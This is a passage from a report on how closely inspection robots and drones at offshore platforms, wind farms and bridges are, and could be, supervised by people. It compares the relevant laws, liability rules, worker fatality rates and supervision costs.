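The article is more likely to matter for software that analyzes inspection data. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes AI that is a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A program that detects a gas leak and shuts a valve could easily qualify. A program that marks possible cracks on a bridge for an engineer to examine probably would not, because it advises on maintenance rather than managing traffic. The Act also exempts listed systems that only perform a preparatory task, provided they pose no significant risk.

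Much defect-recognition software will therefore probably fall outside Article 14, even though tests have given little reason to trust it without a person checking its results. An owner could still follow the article's requirements voluntarily. The most useful one would be giving the person who checks the results enough time and authority to disagree with the program, since warning people about automation bias does not by itself make them check more carefully.

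### Owners' duties offshore

Norwegian petroleum regulations mostly set goals and let companies choose how to meet them. The company that operates a field must prevent serious equipment failures through a maintenance programme that includes monitoring the equipment's condition. It must also provide enough competent people and make sure its contractors follow the rules.

None of these duties requires a person to look at a pipe directly, so a robot can do that work. But an operator remains responsible for inspection even if it buys it as a service. If a contractor's underwater vehicle misses a damaged pipeline, the regulator will still expect the operator to explain how it checked that the method was good enough. The same applied to remote supervision in the Valemon audit, where the regulator held Equinor responsible for all the alarms in its control room.

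British law gives employers a general duty to protect workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. If a drone can collect the same evidence at reasonable cost, an employer may struggle to justify sending someone down a rope to get it. An employer who uses the drone must also show that it is safe for people nearby.

The regulator must also accept a safety case for an offshore oil or gas installation in British waters before the installation can operate. The company must identify the equipment that safety depends on and have independent, competent people verify that it is suitable and in good condition. Those people could use a robot's measurements, but their judgement must be independent of the company's. Under a separate duty, the company must periodically assess the installation's integrity and repair any damage.

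Wind farms do not need such a safety case, although the general duties apply. A company could therefore change its turbine inspections with less involvement from the regulator than for inspections on a gas platform. That is reasonable because a turbine failure usually endangers far fewer people.

### The team leader at the bridge

The U.S. National Bridge Inspection Standards require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge throughout several kinds of inspection, including initial, routine, in-depth and underwater inspections. Most bridges need a routine inspection at least every two years, though states may allow longer intervals for bridges in good condition.

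A team leader must complete an approved training course and meet one of several combinations of education and experience. A licensed professional engineer needs six months of bridge inspection experience, while someone without an engineering qualification needs five years. People who inspect critical steel members at arm's length need extra training.

The standards do not require the team leader to steer the drone, and they do not prohibit autonomous flight. But a drone that is kept in a box beside the bridge and flies with nobody on site cannot carry out the routine inspection. It can take extra photographs between inspections, which may be its best use. Photographs taken from a few metres away also do not satisfy the arm's-length requirement, however sharp they are.

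Having a person at the bridge is useful because they can tap, scrape and measure whatever looks wrong, and close the road at once if necessary. Requiring someone to be there does less to ensure that they find the damage, as the missed fracture at Memphis showed. A practical exam in finding cracks would improve safety more than a stricter rule about where team leaders must be.

The standards also require a registered professional engineer to be responsible for calculating how much load the bridge can carry, even if software does the arithmetic. If the result is less than 3 tons, the owner has to close the bridge. States need procedures for acting promptly on critical findings.

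### Ships without crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary for now, but the IMO plans a mandatory version that would take effect in 2032. Under the code, every ship has a human master, however autonomous it is. The master may work on shore but needs the means to intervene when necessary.

The code covers large cargo ships under the IMO's main safety treaty, so it excludes underwater vehicles and most of the small vessels that survey wind farms. National rules cover those small vessels. Britain's workboat code, for example, has had an annex on remotely operated vessels since 2023. International collision rules also require every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by other available means. These rules were written for vessels with a crew on the bridge, and regulators still disagree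 about how far cameras and microphones can meet the lookout requirement.

No comparable international code covers underwater vehicles that work from a platform. Their supervision depends mainly on the field operator's general duties, the supplier's contract and, if the vehicle needs a ship, that ship's rules. This may explain why supervision of underwater robots varies so much between sites.

### Who answers for the damage

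The law can assign the duty to supervise and liability for damage to different parties. Part 107 makes the remote pilot responsible for the flight, though an employer may also be liable for the pilot's mistakes. Part 108 would make the company mainly responsible. That seems fairer when the company has chosen the drone, the number of aircraft per coordinator and the length of the shift. Blaming a coordinator who was watching eight drones and could not directly control any of them would do little to prevent another accident.

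In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person, such as a passer-by hurt by a faulty drone, has to prove that a defect in the product caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update. The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so if a faulty drone breaks a turbine blade, the wind farm's owner has to rely on the contract, insurance or ordinary negligence law.

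Norwegian petroleum law makes a field's licence holders liable for pollution damage even if they were not at fault. Replacing a human inspector with a robot would not change that, so they would bear much of the cost if cheaper inspection missed a leak.

Contracts for inspection services should state who pays for a missed defect as well as for a lost robot. They should also state who keeps the original data, because without it neither side can show whether the robot failed to photograph the defect or the person reviewing the images overlooked it.

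The table shows what each set of rules requires for the three jobs. "Not covered" means the rules set no specific requirement, though general safety or liability law may still apply.

| Rules and status | Moving | Reading | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107, in force | One pilot per drone, who can redirect it and keeps it in sight, unless the FAA grants a waiver | Not covered | Not covered |
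| US Part 108, proposed | Company responsible; a coordinator gives simple commands | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU drone rules, in force | Depends on risk; flight without a pilot able to intervene is possible with authorisation | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU Machinery Regulation, from January 2027 | Supervisor can see the machine, receives alerts and can stop it | Not covered | Not covered |
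| EU AI Act, Article 14, postponed to 2027–2028 | Mostly left to machinery and aviation rules | People able to override high-risk systems; many crack-finding programs probably exempt | Same, if a high-risk system recommends or takes the action |
| Norwegian and British offshore duties, in force | Operator or employer has to ensure safe work | Competent people; independent verification on British oil and gas installations | Operator responsible for maintenance and repair |
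| US bridge inspection standards, in force | No pilot required by these standards | Qualified team leader at the bridge; arm's-length inspection of critical steel | Registered engineer responsible for load rating; owner closes unsafe bridges |
| IMO code for autonomous ships, voluntary | Human master with means to intervene | Not covered | Not covered |

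## Which tasks justify a supervisor, and how close a one?

A supervisor is worth paying for when a fault would be serious, slow enough for a person to stop, and visible on a screen or flagged by an alarm. Most routine inspection missions therefore need someone on call ashore rather than someone watching throughout.

### The dangers that robots replace

Commercial diving has been one of the most dangerous jobs. *Deaths Associated with Occupational Diving* puts the death rate among American divers in the 1990s at 180 per 100,000 a year, 40 times the average for all workers. Their work included inspecting oil rigs and bridges. *Survey and Analysis of Fatal Accidents* (2023) gives estimates of 112 per 100,000 in France and about 233 in Belgium, though the Belgian figure is based on only seven deaths in four decades.

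Norwegian offshore diving has a much better recent record. Havtil's *Rapport fra Havindustritilsynets dykkedatabase DSYS* records no deaths since 1987 in saturation diving, in which divers live under pressure in a chamber between dives. But divers there have spent only about 1.3 million hours in saturation over the past 20 years, so by the 3/*n* rule the death rate could still be as high as about 230 per 100 million hours. In 2025 one diver lost the main gas supply and had to switch to gas from the diving bell. Havtil also notes that diving has shifted from inspection to construction and repair, so new inspection robots can probably prevent few diving deaths off Norway.

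Rope access appears safer than its reputation suggests. Members of IRATA, the industry's trade association, reported six deaths in 132.6 million working hours from 2020 to 2024 (IRATA, 2025). About half of those hours were spent on the rope, and at least one death happened off it, so the death rate on the rope was at most about 7.5 per 100 million hours. Ill health was an underlying cause of both deaths in 2024.

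Figures for lesser injuries are much less reliable. IRATA's members reported 109 injuries among 32,715 workers in 2024, or one for every 300. Petzl, a maker of climbing equipment, states in its *Impact report 2024* that about 40% of rope access technicians report a work injury in the past 12 months. Petzl describes a broader profession that includes tree and stage work, but many minor injuries probably also go unreported.

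Helicopter travel is more dangerous per hour. In *Helicopter Safety Study 4*, Kråkenes, Evjemo and colleagues (2023) calculated 0.9 deaths per million person flight hours in Norway from 1999 to 2019, and 3.4 in Britain. One crash in 2016 caused all 13 Norwegian deaths, so the Norwegian rate is very uncertain. British accidents became much rarer after 2010, and the British offshore industry's trade body, OEUK, reports no fatal accidents in 2024 in *Health & Safety*. But Havtil (2026) still considers helicopters a large share of the risk to Norwegian offshore workers.

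The table compares these jobs with marine contracting and with oil and gas production. The marine contracting data come from IMCA's *Annual Safety Statistics Report 2025*, and the oil and gas data come from JPT's *Report presents complex safety picture as fatalities rise but fatality rate dips* (2025).

| Work | Period | Hours | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation diving, Norway | 2006–2025 | 1.3 million | 0 | Unknown; up to about 230 |
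| Offshore helicopter travel, Britain | 1999–2019 | About 11 million | 38 | 340 |
| Offshore helicopter travel, Norway | 1999–2019 | About 14 million | 13 | 90 |
| Rope access, IRATA members | 2020–2024 | 132.6 million | 6 | 4.5 |
| Oil and gas production, worldwide | 2024 | 4.16 billion | 32 | 0.77 |
| Marine contracting, worldwide | 2025 | 1.02 billion | 7 | 0.69 |

IMCA leaves out deaths from illness. Without the two deaths in 2024, the rope access rate would fall to 3, still about four times the rate for marine contracting.

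Travel can be more dangerous than the inspection itself. Suppose a technician flies for an hour each way to work one 12-hour shift on ropes. At these rates, the flights carry a risk of death of 1.8 in a million (Norwegian rate) to 6.8 in a million (British rate), and the shift carries a risk of about 0.5 in a million. Over a two-week stay, the risk from rope work would add up to about 7.6 in a million, about four times the flight risk at the Norwegian rate but only slightly more than at the British rate. A robot that ends the rope work but still needs a crew flown out to launch it therefore removes only part of the danger.

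Remote supervision keeps most of the safety gain if the supervisor stays away from the site. Thomas's *Robots versus humans* describes blade robots from Aerones whose operators stay on the ground, and a BladeBUG crawler that can send its ultrasonic data to an expert anywhere in the world. At an offshore turbine, the Aerones operators would have to be on a boat or the turbine's base, so they would avoid the ropes but not the journey. The pilot who flew the Edvard Grieg drone from Stavanger avoided both. Removing that pilot would save money but would not make anyone safer.

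### What supervision costs

The companies behind the deployments described earlier have not published what their supervisors cost or how many missions they lost because no pilot or link was available. Individual cases are known, such as the indoor drone flight that a German fire brigade called off because of a weak signal, but they don't show how often this happens.

Staffing gives a rough idea of what supervision costs. Covering one control-room seat for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people, allowing for holidays and sickness. The cost per robot depends on how many robots share that seat.

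The ExRobotics robot on the Shell platform shows how many robots one supervisor might cover. If it made 360 half-hour rounds in six months, watching them all would take 180 hours. If the 20% of missions that needed help took ten minutes each, someone on call would spend 12 hours helping. Having a supervisor on call instead of watching would therefore save 168 hours, and removing the supervisor altogether would save only another 12. The owner must still pay someone to be available, but 20 such robots would need only about nine hours of help a week in total.

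Requiring a working link also means losing some missions. If the link fails at random 2% of the time, the owner loses about one round in 50, which hardly matters. But a storm may well cut the link just when the owner most wants to check for damage.

An owner can compare these costs with a simple calculation. Supervision pays for itself when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of a harmful fault on a mission, *s* the chance that the supervisor prevents the harm, *L* the resulting loss and *c* the cost of supervising the mission. For example, suppose a fault costs €200,000 and a supervisor prevents half of such losses. If watching costs €50 a mission, it pays when faults occur more than once in 2,000 missions. If being on call costs €5 a mission, it pays above one in 20,000.

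These prices are invented, but they show why an owner could justify ending continuous watching much earlier than on-call cover. Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 clean missions, while ruling out 1 in 20,000 takes about 60,000. If a person is too slow to prevent a collision, *s* is close to zero, and watching for one is not worthwhile at any realistic fault rate.

In Autonomy Global's *From Rigs To Refineries*, the consultant Nate Ernst argues that robots often seem to cost more than traditional methods until owners count hazardous labour, rework and downtime. Owners should also count supervision and recovery.

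### Every mission, exceptions only, or none

James Concannon of BladeBUG told Thomas that he doubts there will ever be "zero human interaction" with turbine robots. The British regulators and assurance bodies that discussed inspection robots in 2024 went further than this prediction and wanted proof that a person can intervene when needed.

The best argument for keeping someone able to intervene in every mission is that nobody can predict everything that could go wrong. Once a site has a good communications link, a stop command is easy to add and could prevent a loss from a problem that no monitor was designed to detect. Having a supervisor also makes it clear who is responsible, which Aerones' chief executive, Dainis Kruze, says customers want. But being able to intervene is little help if the supervisor doesn't notice the problem or if the switch doesn't work, as happened at Goodwood.

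Comparing missions in which robots lost contact with missions in which they stayed connected could test this position. If robots that lost contact finished as safely as the others over thousands of comparable missions, there would be much less reason to require a link for every mission. More accidents among them would make the requirement look sensible.

Haagensen of Ocean Infinity, who argues that autonomy redistributes control, is closer to the second position, in which people are on call for exceptions. Rodica Mihai's proposed safe mode for drilling would support this arrangement by giving the person time to understand the problem. Matt Falk, technical chief of the inspection company Zeitview, describes something similar for reading data. He told Thomas that as AI learns to find cracks, people can look for erosion, and when it learns that too, they can move on to other anomalies.

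On-call supervision uses people where they are most useful and spares them hours of watching a robot that rarely fails. However, it relies on the robot to detect when it needs help, and several robots may call at once. A full-shift trial with unannounced faults would show whether supervisors respond in time. If they don't, the owner needs fewer robots per person, closer supervision or a safe state that the robots can hold for longer. If nearly every call is about something as minor as a misplaced toolbox, the owner could reasonably let the robots handle more of these problems alone.

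Julien Dupont of InnovateEnergy comes closest to the third position, in which routine supervision disappears. He told Autonomy Global that robots and drones, including ones that grind and paint steel, will eventually run "pretty much autonomously". This too is a prediction, and he does not rule out keeping someone on call.

The evidence on human performance supports his position more strongly than his own arguments do. Supervisors react too slowly to prevent many collisions, lose concentration when little happens, and sometimes cause accidents themselves, as the pilot who restarted the drone in Northumberland did. Where automation handles a hazard better than a person, keeping the person in charge of it adds cost and another source of error. A robot without a supervisor could also inspect more often, including when the link is down.

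A long record of people catching almost no dangerous faults that the automatic monitors had missed would support removing supervisors, while a record of such catches would count against it. No company has published either, so the case for removal is not yet convincing for whole missions, though it is for particular hazards, such as a drone about to hit a blade. On-call cover is the better default for routine robot movement because it keeps most of the savings and some protection against surprises.

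### Four questions for four tasks

The right amount of supervision for a task depends on how bad the worst outcome is, how fast it could happen, whether anyone can undo it, and whether a person could see it and act in time. The answers below assume that the robot is within its normal operating limits and its communication link is working.

| Task | Worst plausible outcome | How fast | Can it be undone? | Could a person act in time? |
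|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge-reading round by a ground robot | It misses a developing fault or blocks an escape route | Usually minutes to days | A bad reading, yes; an injury, no | Usually, with an alert |
| Drone flight close to a turbine blade | It damages the blade or falls on someone | Seconds or less | No | Rarely |
| Turning a subsea valve | It releases oil or gas | Minutes to prepare, seconds once the valve moves | The valve perhaps; a spill, no | Before the turn, yes; during it, often not |
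| Closing a bridge after a suspected crack | The bridge stays open and collapses | Unknown: minutes to years | A closure, yes; a collapse, no | Yes, if someone reports the crack |

An on-call supervisor is enough for **the gauge round**, because a robot that meets an obstacle can stop and wait, and a supervisor who doubts a reading can send it back for another. During an alarm, the robot should move out of escape routes automatically, because people may need them before anyone on shore responds. It should not replace fixed gas detectors, since a leak may start just after the robot has passed.

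A drone in flight needs automatic collision protection because a person would usually react too late. A supervisor is more useful before take-off, when there is time to confirm that the turbine rotor is locked, the wind is within limits and nobody is standing below. If the drone stops unexpectedly, someone should check its surroundings and its next movement before letting it resume.

When a robot turns a valve, software should limit the force, because the arm could break something before an operator saw it straining. A person should also approve which valve the robot turns, in which direction and when, as the crisis-team member did at the burned German plant. The person makes that one decision and doesn't have to steer the robot.

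A supervisor can also approve actions over a link that is too weak for steering. When an acoustic link takes a minute and a half to send one photograph, the supervisor can't use it to guide an arm but can still check the number on a valve, provided the vehicle can hold still in the meantime.

A person needs to decide whether to close the bridge. A needless closure is expensive and disruptive, but the owner can reverse it within hours, whereas the harm from leaving a dangerous bridge open may be irreversible. An inspector who sees a serious fracture should therefore be able to close the bridge immediately, and a qualified engineer should decide when to reopen it.

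Software should not close a bridge every time it flags a photograph. In the earlier example, only about one flagged photograph in 29 showed a real crack, and many real cracks don't justify a closure. Automatic closure makes more sense when a sensor detects sudden movement of the span, because people could die while waiting for an engineer to respond. An engineer should still decide whether to reopen the bridge.

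Time to decide helps only if someone knows a decision is needed. At Memphis, requiring a person to decide on closures would not have helped until someone, or some program, noticed the fracture.

### The second drone

The four questions work badly for two drones that share the same weakness. After losing the first of the two drones that hit the crane in Arizona, Amazon had time to keep the second on the ground. But if each flight is judged separately, the answers are the same for both and suggest that only better obstacle avoidance could have helped.

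The scheme fails here because it treats each mission separately. An owner with several robots also has to ask the questions about the fleet: could the same fault or obstacle affect the next robot, and is there time to stop that robot? If the robots share a route or a software version, the answer to both will often be yes, even when nobody could have saved the first robot.

Software could hold further launches whenever a robot goes missing without explanation, until a person finds the cause and releases them. But if each of 50 robots unexpectedly lost contact once a month, the owner would face more than one hold a day, and staff might start lifting holds without looking for the cause. The hold should therefore cover only robots that share the route, site or software involved, and it should end automatically if the missing robot reports that it is safe.
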